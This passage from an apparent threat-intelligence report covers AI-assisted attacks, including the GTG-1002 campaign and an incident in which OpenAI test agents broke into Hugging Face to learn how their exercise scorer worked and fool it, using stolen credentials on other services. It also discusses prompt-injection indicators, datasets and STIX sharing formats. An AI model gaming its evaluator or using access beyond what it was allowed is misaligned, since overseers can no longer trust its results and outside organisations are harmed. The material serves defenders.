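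The usual formula for cyber risk multiplies its components, so a zero in one gives a total of zero. Suppose an inexperienced user accidentally gets an AI agent to produce a self-spreading attack program, and the case scores 0 for intent, 30 for the model's contribution and 25 for impact. Multiplying these scores gives zero, while adding them gives 55. Addition therefore keeps such cases visible to Anthropic's investigators, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

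The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic takes this as a sign that attackers are using AI for riskier work, but says better detection may have contributed. It also claims that the number of such attackers is growing, but the percentages can't support this because the study gives no count for each half of the year.

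Guru and colleagues found that moving between machines was the strongest marker of a dangerous account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. But Anthropic's scoring gives this activity some of its highest weights, which probably explains part of the gap. The team checked another component, technical skill, for circularity by removing it from the score. The six highest-ranked accounts stayed in the same order and the overall ranking barely changed. The researchers report no equivalent check for movement between machines.

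A sample of caught accounts can't represent everyone who misuses Claude. It is less likely to include people who split an attack into innocent-looking questions, or people whose accounts Anthropic banned before much had happened. The requirement for detail may also explain why 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, because an agent that runs commands for hours leaves a fuller record than a short conversation does. The 69% in the table is therefore a share of well-documented, banned accounts, and the share among attackers in general is unknown.

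The study also uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, although one group can hold many accounts and a pooled account can serve several groups. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* includes 11 months of the same Anthropic data, so results based on that data are not a second source for the study's findings.

A SOC can use the technique numbers to check that it has rules for common behaviour. It will learn almost nothing about protecting its own chatbot, because the study is about misuse. Anthropic doesn't report in the study how many of the 832 accounts had been stolen from paying customers. That figure would have been valuable evidence about attacks on AI systems.

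### The dispute over GTG-1002

The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group whose campaign it disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. It reported that the group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

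Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's estimate that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, at times making several requests per second. That percentage depends heavily on what counts as work, since an agent can send thousands of requests while a person makes the few decisions that determine where the campaign goes. People also had to validate "all claimed results" carefully because Claude hallucinated, according to a passage of Anthropic's report quoted by The Blaze.

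Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators. Roccia had made the same complaint about Anthropic's report of March 2025, which described four cases without IP addresses, account details, malware code or the attackers' prompts. He guessed what the prompts might have been and wrote detection rules for his guesses. The rules may detect some attacks, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether they would have detected the attackers its report described.

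Without indicators for GTG-1002, a company that feared it was one of the 30 targets couldn't search its logs for signs of the attack, and had to trust that Anthropic would have notified it. Outside analysts also couldn't compare the group's servers with those of known Chinese groups, so the attribution depends on Anthropic's judgement.

Providers have reasons to withhold such details. If a provider publishes an address, the attackers learn that someone has found it, and publishing prompts that got past a model's restrictions would help imitators. A victim may not want customers to know about a break-in, whatever legal duties the provider has. Some indicators would also have been poor evidence of an attack. According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 connected Claude Code to open-source security-testing tools, whose hashes would match the copies that many legitimate testers use. Anthropic notified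 affected organisations and says it regularly shares indicators with partners in government and industry.

These reasons justify withholding prompts and victims' names. They are less convincing for server addresses that the attackers have presumably abandoned, since Google publishes indicators from its own cases. Private sharing also does little for a small hospital that isn't one of Anthropic's partners.

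In a later study, published in June 2026, Anthropic found that GTG-1002 used 30 ATT&CK techniques across 13 tactics, including remote login over SSH (T1021.004) and the exploitation of remote services (T1210). Many accounts with medium scores used about as many techniques. Anthropic attributes the group's maximum score to the software it built around Claude, which let the model carry out one stage after another and choose its next step. ATT&CK has no technique ID for this behavior, and Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

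The added detail comes from the same company, so it doesn't corroborate the original claims. Neither the study nor the press coverage names a victim. The Unit 42 and OALABS cases make the campaign more plausible, because outside investigators found evidence of AI agents carrying out real intrusions. Anthropic is a credible witness to what happened in accounts on its own service, but its claims about who was behind those accounts and how much damage they did elsewhere still need a second source.

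### Several accounts of the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face produced much better evidence, because the victim published first and in detail. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from Hugging Face's publications, OpenAI's statements and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

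| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI starts the test runs that lead to the attack |
| 9 to 13 July | The agents carry out the actions that Hugging Face later reconstructs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
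| 27 or 28 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research publish a 91-page analysis |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how much a victim can learn from its own systems. The company found that a malicious dataset ran code on one of its processing machines, and that the attacker then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters. The speed and number of actions indicated an autonomous agent. But Hugging Face couldn't identify the model, and its two guesses, a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions, were both wrong.

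OpenAI had the missing records but was slow to connect them. An internal alert on 19 July pointed to unusual activity involving credentials. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk by OpenAI.

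For the following week, the public knew more about Hugging Face's side of the attack than about OpenAI's, as the title of Forlini (2026) suggests, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents used as a base, and matched them to its own logs. The result was about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, according to an extract in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the exercises, and read some records of search queries.

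The later reports corrected the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had believed they wanted to steal the solutions to the exercises, and OpenAI said much the same on 21 July. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it into accepting those answers as legitimate. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had only commands and logs. Written reasoning is much better evidence of motive than a list of commands, though it may not fully explain an agent's behaviour.

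Hugging Face referred to the attacker as "the agent", while METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. A victim can rarely tell the difference, because hundreds of agents sharing the same servers and stolen credentials look much like one busy intruder.

The outside analysis wasn't fully independent. OpenAI commissioned it, supplied the transcripts and chose which dates it would cover. METR (2026) also accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the investigation. METR disclosed these terms, so readers can take them into account, and Hugging Face has logs it could use to refute a false account of the intrusion. GTG-1002's victims may have similar logs, but they haven't published them.

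The order of publication also matters. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) appeared on 27 July, a month before the full reports. Hundreds of security chiefs reviewed it, which may have improved its advice, but few of them can have seen the evidence. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models in July, but later said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one internal research model had been mainly responsible.

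### What other defenders could use

According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face published details of the attack "because the technique matters more than the incident". Within weeks, the security company Elastic had matched the stages of the attack to ATT&CK and ATLAS numbers and to detection rules it already sold. The rules watch for events such as a data-processing program unexpectedly opening a command line or a service account suddenly reading many stored secrets. They would also catch a human intruder who did the same.

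Elastic worked from public descriptions and doesn't claim that its rules cover everything the agents tried. It recommends these behavioural rules over lists of addresses because the agents kept moving their communications between ordinary public websites. A SOC that blocked those sites would have inconvenienced its own staff and might still have missed the next site the agents used. Elastic also lists behaviours that suggest an AI agent, such as repeating an action that has already worked. It advises using them only as supporting evidence, since badly written scripts also repeat actions.

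Hugging Face told its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It also advised other companies to have a model ready that they can run on their own machines. When its analysts submitted the attack logs to commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The analysts instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, locally, which also kept stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

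OpenAI told JFrog about flaws in Artifactory, the JFrog program that many companies use to store software packages. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for version 7.161.15 list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. A SOC can compare its installed version with that number even if the agents' motives remain in dispute.

In an update to its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It promised to contact the services' owners directly but didn't name the services, so other organisations still depend on a private message to learn whether they were affected, and their customers can't check for themselves.

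## Sharing prompts and other AI indicators in machine-readable form

Elastic had to work from reports written for people when it matched the Hugging Face attack to its detection rules. Intelligence in a format that software can load directly saves much of that work. STIX works well for sharing hashes and IP addresses this way, but version 2.1 has no standard object for a prompt. Researchers and companies have built their own, which differ in what they require of recipients.

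### What a STIX bundle contains

A STIX object is a short record in JSON, a text format made up of named fields and values. A bundle is a file holding several objects. To share the address it found on an infected laptop, the bank from this report's first example might send a bundle containing the four objects below. The address and pattern come from a tutorial by dogesec, a company that sells threat intelligence tools.

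| Object | STIX type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | `ipv4-addr` | The address 198.51.100.1 |
| Indicator | `indicator` | The pattern `[ipv4-addr:value = '198.51.100.1']`, the date from which it applies and the analyst's confidence |
| Technique | `attack-pattern` | Sending commands to a compromised machine, with its ATT&CK number |
| Relationship | `relationship` | A link stating that the indicator *indicates* the technique |

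OASIS Open's *STIX Version 2.1* (2025) keeps the observable separate from the indicator because a judgement can change while the fact behind it stays the same. When the attackers abandon the server, the bank can withdraw the indicator and keep its record of the address. STIX software normally calculates an observable's identifier from its value, so two organisations that record the same address produce the same identifier and a subscriber's database can merge their reports.

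TAXII servers share the bundles as collections of objects, and subscribers' software regularly checks for new objects. Neither STIX nor TAXII includes a check that the contents are correct. In *Trust But Verify*, a study from the SANS Technology Institute, Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o converted 200 indicators into STIX. Every result was valid STIX, but both models dropped or altered some of the values, especially file hashes. Newer models may copy more accurately, but even one wrong character stops a hash from matching its file, and a format check won't reveal the mistake.

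### A custom object for prompts

A SOC might want to share a prompt such as the harmless question about how many states the United States has, which GreyNoise's decoys recorded.

STIX has object types for files, domain names, processes and so on. David Greenwood of dogesec points out that none of them represents natural-language input. Analysts can paste a prompt into a description field, but matching software is unlikely to look for it there.

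STIX lets anyone define a new type, as long as they include a definition that links to a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the type's fields. Greenwood used this to create `ai-prompt`. A program that doesn't recognise the type may ignore it, so `ai-prompt` is only useful between organisations whose software supports it.

Greenwood's `ai-prompt` object holds the text of a prompt but not where it was sent. This seriously limits its use for the question about the states, which is suspicious only when one sender tries it on many models. A STIX pattern can require an observation to repeat a certain number of times within a certain period. But `ai-prompt` has no field for the model's name, so a pattern can't distinguish one sender trying many models from many people asking one chatbot. Greenwood acknowledges the broader problem that the same text may be harmless in one system and dangerous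 in another, and that STIX has no easy way to describe what a system can do.

### Indicators of prompt compromise

Thomas Roccia uses the term "indicator of prompt compromise" for a pattern in a prompt that signals exploitation, abuse or misuse of a model. Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025) summarises his four categories of these indicators.

| Category | Examples | Attack on AI or misuse? |
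|---|---|---|
| Prompt manipulation | Injections, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in code comments | Attack on an AI system |
| Abuse of legitimate functions | Asking for malicious code or persuasive scam messages; extracting confidential data that the model can read | Mostly misuse, but extracting data is an attack |
| Suspicious patterns | Reused templates, lookalike characters, chains of instructions | Either |
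| Abnormal outputs | An answer that reveals a password or the operator's hidden instructions | Usually an attack |

The last category doesn't quite fit the definition, because an output isn't part of a prompt, but it may be the most valuable to a SOC. A password in the model's answer suggests that an attack worked, while an injection in the prompt log shows only that someone tried. To use this category, the SOC has to log answers as well as prompts.

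The second category would be too broad for a shared feed. A company that runs a customer service chatbot wants to know about attempts to extract its customers' data. It has much less use for requests for malware, but both would arrive under the same label. Greenwood uses the four categories as labels on STIX indicators and adds links to ATLAS techniques to describe what the attacker wanted. These links could help the company separate the two, if whoever submitted the prompt chose them carefully.

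### Matching the exact text

Greenwood's original design matches a prompt the way the bank's indicator matches an address. For the question about the states, the pattern would be:

`[ai-prompt:value = 'How many states are there in the United States?']`

An analyst could link this indicator to AML.T0040, the ATLAS technique of querying a model through its programming interface. To use the indicator, the recipient needs a full log of prompts and a tool that recognises `ai-prompt` and compares text. Matching doesn't require a language model, and every recipient gets the same result from the same log.

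The pattern doesn't match if someone rewords the question as "What is the number of US states?" In his follow-up post, Greenwood at dogesec concludes that exact matching can't keep up with people who reword their prompts. Deduplication also fails, because the reworded question gets a new identifier and looks like an unrelated observable.

STIX patterns can include wildcards, so `LIKE '%how many%states%'` would find the phrase inside a longer message. A SOC can also convert everything to lower case and replace lookalike characters before comparing. These measures help with small edits but not with a rewording that shares no words with the original.

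Exact matching is also more useful than Greenwood suggests. People copy prompts from each other, and malware with a hard-coded prompt will probably send the same words every time. In those cases, exact matching takes little computation and is rarely wrong, as with file hashes.

### Carrying a NOVA rule

Greenwood's revised design keeps the `ai-prompt` object but replaces the indicator's pattern with a rule for NOVA, Roccia's open-source tool for finding malicious prompts. Roccia's 2025 post, as copied in the AI Incident Database, compares NOVA's rules to those written in YARA, a language analysts use to describe malicious files. A NOVA rule can combine three kinds of test.

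Keywords are the simplest. A rule for the question about the states might match the word "states", either literally or with a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters.

The semantic test compares meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

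similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it gives 0. Real lists have hundreds of numbers. A prompt passes the test if it scores above the threshold set in the rule.

The last kind of test puts a question to a language model, such as "Does this prompt ask for the number of US states?"

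A condition at the end of the rule combines the results. Greenwood's short example requires a keyword match and a match from either the semantic test or the model. With that condition, a rule for our question would match "What is the number of US states?" because it contains the word "states" and means almost the same thing. The rule would miss the question in Spanish, even if the embedding model handles Spanish well, because the required keyword is missing.

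This weakens Greenwood's claim that NOVA rules still work when someone rewords a prompt. Whether they do depends on the rule's condition, and the full rule he reproduces from a real record also requires a particular keyword. Requiring a keyword makes sense because checking for a word takes almost no compute, while calling a language model for every prompt takes a lot. But such a rule will miss a reworded prompt that leaves out a required keyword.

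| | Exact text | NOVA rule |
|---|---|---|
| Records needed | Full text of prompts | Full text of prompts |
| Software needed | A tool that supports `ai-prompt` and STIX patterns | The NOVA engine |
| Models needed | None | An embedding model, a language model or both, depending on the rule |
| Reworded prompt | Missed | Found if the required keywords are still there |
| Same result for every recipient | Yes | Not necessarily |

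Recipients may get different results because the rules in Greenwood's posts don't name the models to use. Similarity scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable. The semantic tests in his sample rule use a threshold of 0.2. If the scores are cosine similarities, that threshold is low, and the rule might match far more or far fewer prompts with a different embedding model. A sender who wants others to reproduce a result should name the models along with the rule.

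A language model has to read a prompt to judge it, so an injection in the prompt may influence the verdict. If the SOC uses an outside company's model, it also sends that company its users' conversations.

STIX allows `nova` as a pattern type, although it isn't one of the standard's suggested values. A receiving tool may accept the indicator without being able to run the rule. Elastic, for example, can import indicators from the threat intelligence platform OpenCTI and filter them by pattern type, including custom types. The rule is then in the SOC's database, but it detects nothing until the SOC runs NOVA over its prompts.

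### PromptIntel and its OpenCTI connector

Roccia also developed PromptIntel, a shared collection of adversarial prompts that other programs can download as JSON. The idea, the rule language and the feed fit together well because one person created all three, but adoption by other people would be better evidence that the categories work in practice.

Greenwood reproduces one complete record. It concerns a prompt that asks a model to write code for running commands sent over a network.

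| Field | Value in the sample record |
|---|---|
| Author and date | Ben McCarthy, 5 November 2025 |
| Category and threat | Abuse; malware generation |
| Severity | Medium |
| Model | GPT-4 |
| Threat actor | "anonymous researcher" |
| Malware hashes | Six |
| Reference links | None |
| Views | 95 |
| Average user score | 0, from 0 ratings |

The record also contains the prompt, a NOVA rule, a description of the impact and an empty field for suggested mitigations. The severity is "medium" in the record but "high" in the rule, so a SOC that sorts alerts by severity has to choose which rating to use.

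This is a case of misuse, because the prompt asks a model for malicious code. A SOC protecting a chatbot would probably get more from the six hashes, which it can compare with files on its computers, than from the prompt. But it is unclear from the record how the files relate to the prompt. Someone may have found the prompt inside malware that criminals were using, or a researcher may have built the files as a demonstration. The phrase "Anonymous researcher" suggests the second explanation, but the record has no link that would settle the question.

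Greenwood's conversion makes this worse because it creates a STIX threat actor for every name in the threat actor field. Software that loads the result will list "anonymous researcher" alongside criminal groups and spies. An analyst who later counts the threat actors targeting language models could include researchers in the total.

Filigran's *PromptIntel* describes a connector that imports the feed into OpenCTI, which Filigran makes. For each prompt, the connector creates an `ai-prompt` observable and an indicator that matches the prompt's exact text. If the record includes a NOVA rule, the connector also adds a NOVA indicator, so the recipient gets both of Greenwood's designs. The connector links the exact-text indicator to the prompt with a "based-on" relationship, whereas Greenwood's conversion links the NOVA indicator to the prompt with a "detects" relationship. A search that follows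 only one of these relationship types would miss links that use the other.

The connector also adds a sighting whenever a record includes a NOVA rule. In STIX, a sighting normally means that someone saw the object it refers to, such as an indicator that matched entries in a company's logs. Greenwood suggests adding sightings when someone observes a prompt in a production system, which would be valuable evidence. But the connector can apparently add one just because someone wrote a rule. Until Filigran explains what these sightings refer to, a SOC shouldn't count them as attacks.

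Filigran calls PromptIntel collaborative but does not say how many contributors or entries it has, or how many entries come from real attacks. The sample record has no field that would make it possible to count entries from real attacks. A SOC would learn more from a field marking each entry as "seen in an attack", "demonstrated" or "invented for testing", much like MITRE's maturity labels, than from the number of views.

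Importing such a feed also carries a small risk. Some entries are prompt injections, and if the SOC uses an AI assistant to summarise new intelligence, the assistant will read them and may follow them.

### Why a user rating isn't confidence

Greenwood's conversion copies PromptIntel's average user score into the STIX confidence field, which runs from 0 to 100 and should reflect how sure the producer is that the information is correct. The sample record has a score of 0 because nobody had rated it, so the converted indicator would also have a confidence of 0, as though someone had examined it and found no reason to believe it.

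Many SOCs load only indicators above a certain confidence. A SOC that set the limit at 50 would reject every new PromptIntel entry until users had rated it, including any that describe ongoing attacks. In STIX, omitting the confidence field already indicates that nobody has made a judgement.

When a record has ratings, Greenwood's conversion uses the average as the confidence value without rescaling it. If users rate prompts out of five, a perfect average would become a confidence of 5 out of 100. Even with the right scale, a rating might reflect how clever or useful a prompt seemed rather than whether an attacker had used it.

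OpenCTI's connector calculates its scores from both severity and community ratings. This keeps unrated entries from all scoring zero, but it mixes how much damage a prompt could do with how much other users liked the entry. An invented prompt with high severity could therefore outrank a less severe one from a real attack.

Greenwood's indicator for the exact-match design has a confidence of 85, a figure he chose for the example. His later dogesec post, *Representing Admiralty Codes in STIX Without Giving Up Interoperability*, describes how to attach a more suitable kind of grade, an Admiralty code, which has a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. F6, which means that the analyst can't judge either, would be a fair grade for the sample record.

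### Public collections of prompts

Researchers have also published large collections of prompts as ordinary datasets. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (May 2025) sorts eleven of them into three grades, and Krawczyk and colleagues repeat the results in their review. The table lists ten of the eleven, with sizes where the two sources give them.

| Grade | Dataset | Size | Contents and defects |
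|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | Qualifire Prompt Injections Benchmark | 5,000 | 60% harmless and 40% jailbreaks, mostly in English |
| Recommended | Prompt Injection Attack Dataset | 3,750 | Harmless prompts and several kinds of injection |
| Recommended | Multilingual Prompt Injections | 1,000 | Seven European languages; simple attacks; no labels |
| Recommended | Prompt Injection Safety Dataset | 60,000 | Separate labels for harmless prompts, injections and harmful requests |
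| Use with caution | Jayavibhav Prompt Injection | Over 262,000 | Some "harmless" samples may still cause toxic answers |
| Use with caution | Deepset Prompt Injections | 662 | Mainly politically biased prompts |
| Not recommended | HackAPrompt | 602,000 | No labels; a narrow range of attacks |
| Not recommended | Prompt Injection Cleaned Dataset | | HackAPrompt again, with unreliable labels |
| Not recommended | Mosscap Prompt Injection | | Repetitive, unlabelled entries from a hacking game |
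| Not recommended | Prompt Injection Password/Secret | | Probably the work of one participant |

The size of a prompt dataset is a poor guide to its quality. HackAPrompt is ten times larger than any recommended dataset, and combining it with the "cleaned" version would count many prompts twice. Krawczyk and colleagues also mention an ungraded set of 199 jailbreaks, 129 of which are paraphrases of the other 70. Paraphrases are useful for testing whether a rule still works when an attack is reworded, but they don't add new attacks to the set.

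The grades aren't entirely consistent. HackAPrompt loses marks for missing labels, but the multilingual dataset is recommended even though it has none either. The reason may be that the multilingual dataset contains only injections, so a user can treat every sample as malicious.

The Prompt Injection Safety Dataset makes the most useful distinction, separating injections from direct requests for harmful behaviour. This is close to the difference between attacking an AI system and misusing it, and PromptIntel would benefit from drawing the distinction as clearly.

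None of this is evidence about who attacks AI systems. Players in a hacking game try to make a model reveal a password because that is how they win. Loading 602,000 of their attempts into a SOC as indicators would be a mistake. A well-labelled dataset can still help test a detection rule, and its harmless samples matter as much as the attacks.

### CrowdStrike's names for injection methods

Defenders can also share the name of a method without sharing any prompts. The security company CrowdStrike maintains a taxonomy of prompt injection methods in which each method has an ID, according to the company's introduction to it. The taxonomy covers prompt injection in much more detail than ATLAS does.

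The IDs separate how a prompt arrives from what it does. IM0005, Unwitting User Delivery, covers attackers who persuade someone, for instance through a social media post, to paste a malicious prompt into their own chatbot. PT0201, Trigger-Activated Rule Addition, covers a prompt that plants an instruction to take effect later. An analyst can use both IDs to describe one attack. IM0005 is particularly useful because the log would show the injection coming from the victim.

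CrowdStrike (2026) added 18 techniques to its *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* on 7 July, bringing the total to more than 200. Its earlier post, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, gave a total of more than 150, and the taxonomy's download page advertises more than 220. As with ATLAS, these totals count named methods, whether or not any criminal has tried them.

A threat feed can easily turn a list of names into a warning about attacks, as happened with the July announcement. CraftedSignal's *CrowdStrike Uncovers New Prompt Injection Techniques* (2026), an entry in a machine-readable threat feed, rates the announcement "high" in severity and attaches 38 indicators. Another entry, CraftedSignal's *CrowdStrike Uncovers New Prompt Injection Techniques Targeting AI Agents* (2026), rates the same announcement "medium". In a third, CraftedSignal tells readers that adversaries are exploiting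 the techniques, but the entry's data fields list no attackers and mark exploitation as "false".

A list of techniques seems unlikely to yield 38 useful indicators. One detection rule that CraftedSignal recommends looks for connections to evilcorp.corp, which is almost certainly a made-up name from an example. A SOC that loaded all three entries automatically would have three warnings from one blog post and a rule for a domain that no attacker is likely to use, even though the JSON was valid.

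### Cisco's proposal for STIX and TAXII

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) propose adding fields and defined terms for AI attacks to STIX and TAXII. Organisations could then report an attempt to poison a model or a pattern of prompt injection through the systems they already use to exchange hashes and addresses. The terms would come from Cisco's framework, which has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques.

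Reusing STIX is sensible, because few SOCs would install a second system just for AI. But the proposal is only a paragraph long and doesn't specify any fields. Greenwood's `ai-prompt` covers far less, but developers can download its schema and use it. TAXII probably needs little change, since it can already carry custom STIX objects.

Cisco's framework would also give defenders another set of codes to translate, alongside those of ATLAS and CrowdStrike, and the codes aren't yet stable enough for software to rely on. AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the main text of the report but "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix. Objective OB-002 is data theft in one place and jailbreaks in the other. A reader can work out which meaning fits, but a program that receives only "OB-002" can't determine whether someone has stolen data or gotten a chatbot to break its rules.

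## Measuring the quality of feeds

A feed can be valid STIX and still be full of made-up domains, so a SOC needs another way to judge the contents. Researchers have developed measures for feeds of IP addresses and file hashes, and most of the feeds they tested had large gaps. Nobody seems to have published similar measurements for a feed about attacks on AI systems.

### The measures and their formulas

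*Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) defines six measures for comparing feeds. The table applies five of them to an invented feed, A, with 200 IP addresses. In the formulas, n(A) is the number of entries in A, K is a set of addresses known to have taken part in attacks, O is all the other feeds combined, and N is a set of addresses known to be harmless.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
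|---|---|---|
| Volume | n(A) | 200 addresses |
| Coverage | n(A ∩ K) ÷ n(K) | A has 12 of 40 known attack servers: 30% |
| Exclusive contribution | n(A − O) ÷ n(A) | 50 of the 200 addresses are in no other feed: 25% |
| Latency | Date in A − earliest date in any feed | Another feed had the address on 1 March and A had it on 8 March: 7 days |
| Accuracy | At most n(A − N) ÷ n(A) | 20 of the 200 addresses belong to harmless sites: at most 90% |

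Measured accuracy is only an upper limit on true accuracy, because researchers can often show that an address is harmless but can rarely show that all the others are malicious. A high exclusive contribution could mean that the feed's owner sees attacks nobody else does, but a list of random addresses would also score close to 100%. Latency can be measured only for entries that appear in at least two feeds.

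The sixth measure, differential contribution, compares a feed with one other feed. It is the share of feed A's entries that feed B lacks, so the order of the two feeds matters. If a small feed has 100 addresses and a large one has 10,000, including 90 of the small feed's, someone with the large feed would find only 10% of the small one new, while someone with the small feed would find 99.1% of the large one new. Li and colleagues swap A and B when they explain how a buyer should use the measure.

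### How little conventional feeds overlapped

Li and colleagues applied these measures to 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of malware hashes, mostly using data from December 2017 to July 2018. The feeds came from public blocklists, Facebook's exchange for threat data and two paid services. Their volume varied widely. For example, of two feeds that listed machines scanning the internet, one had over 361,000 addresses and the other had 1,572.

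A few feeds overlapped substantially, but most didn't, and most indicators appeared in only one feed. The researchers also analysed data from two periods two years apart and got consistent results. They think different kinds of monitoring probably catch different attacks. If so, a customer with one feed would miss most of the attacks the others detected, even if every entry in it was correct.

More expensive feeds had the same problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) studied two market leaders among vendors that charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The licences don't let customers share the data with researchers, so one team member took an internship at an organisation that subscribed to both. The vendors' names remain secret.

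Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 threat actors, yet only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those actors appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. The shared indicators appeared in one feed about a month after the other, on average. Bouwman and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the vendors' feeds and four large open feeds.

They treated an indicator as valid for 360 days to make overlap easier to find, whereas Li and colleagues had used 30 days for feeds without expiry dates. However, they could match only about 30% of the indicators to an actor on their common list, so the result for the 22 actors leaves out most of the data.

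If two vendors drew their indicators independently from the same pool, the share of one vendor's indicators that the other also had would estimate the other's coverage. On that assumption, each vendor missed the great majority of what these attackers used. The assumption is doubtful, because the vendors monitor different customers and may see different campaigns by the same group. Even so, the small overlap makes it unlikely that either feed was close to complete.

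In 14 interviews, Bouwman and colleagues found that buyers preferred small, carefully selected feeds because these took up less of their analysts' time. Buyers rarely used formal measures of quality, and price hardly mattered to them. Eleven of the interviewees worked in the Netherlands and three in Japan, so the answers may not be typical. Still, the preference makes sense for a SOC that already has more alerts than it can investigate.

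The feed data in both studies ends in 2018, so neither study shows how good a particular feed is today. They still give buyers a reason to ask vendors for coverage and latency figures instead of the number of indicators.

A feed can also be accurate but contain mostly entries unrelated to its subject. *Helping hands*, a study of a large sharing community formed during the pandemic, found that only 1.4% to 3.6% of the domains on its blocklist were related to COVID-19. Most of the rest were ordinary abuse such as phishing, for which defenders already had other tools. The COVID-19 domains were more useful because existing abuse detection systems had already detected only 25.1% of them when the community listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list.

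### Why AI feeds are harder to measure

In their review of the reliability of AI threat intelligence sources, Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature and reliable, and the coverage of malicious model repositories very limited. These judgements are sensible, but the review doesn't calculate coverage, latency or accuracy for any source, or cite anyone who has. A vendor may have measured its own feed privately. The closest published equivalent to such a measurement is HiddenLayer's grading of prompt datasets, but those datasets are for testing filters.

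The conventional measures could be applied to some of the intelligence right away. File hashes from malicious models can be treated like any other file hashes, and CVE numbers make it easy to tell whether two lists contain the same flaw. KEV's latency for the LiteLLM flaw CVE-2026-40217, for example, was at least 140 days, counting from the first trade press coverage of the attacks. Coverage of exploited AI flaws would be harder to calculate. VulnCheck's list of 28 could serve as the known set, but nobody knows how many exploited flaws it omits.

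Prompts are harder to measure, first because it is not always clear when two entries are the same. Two feeds might contain the same injection in different words. An exact comparison would find no overlap and credit each feed with an exclusive entry. Comparing by meaning would find the match, but the result would depend on the embedding model and the threshold, so a vendor could raise its exclusive contribution by making the comparison stricter.

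Measuring coverage also requires an agreed set of true attacks, which doesn't exist for prompt injection. Web scans find injected text without showing whether any model followed it, and many of the documented successes come from researchers. Even if investigators agreed on a set, it would be small. If it held five attacks, adding one to a feed that already contained three would raise its coverage from 60% to 80%, so a difference of that size would be a poor reason to choose one feed over another.

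Accuracy is harder to define for prompts than for files. Li and colleagues note that feeds of file hashes only grow, because a malicious file doesn't change and won't become harmless later. The text of a prompt doesn't change either, but its effect depends on the system that reads it. "List the email addresses of all customers in Leeds" is routine in a marketing department's assistant and an attack on a public chatbot with access to the same database. A feed entry for this prompt would be correct for one subscriber and wrong for the other, so the feed has no single accuracy figure. Researchers could measure accuracy separately for each kind of system if the entries recorded which kind the prompt was aimed at.

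In the meantime, a subscriber could borrow the approach of *Helping hands* and sort 100 recent entries from an "AI threat" feed by hand into attacks on AI systems, misuse of AI, and neither. This would take an afternoon and show whether the feed is about what the SOC protects. The analyst could then check how many of the relevant entries the SOC's existing tools already detect.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

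A feed with no wrong entries can still swamp a SOC with false alarms, because harmless prompts may resemble malicious ones. As an illustration, suppose a company's chatbots receive a million prompts a day, ten of them malicious. A detection rule that catches 90% of the malicious prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine correct ones.

true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

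false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

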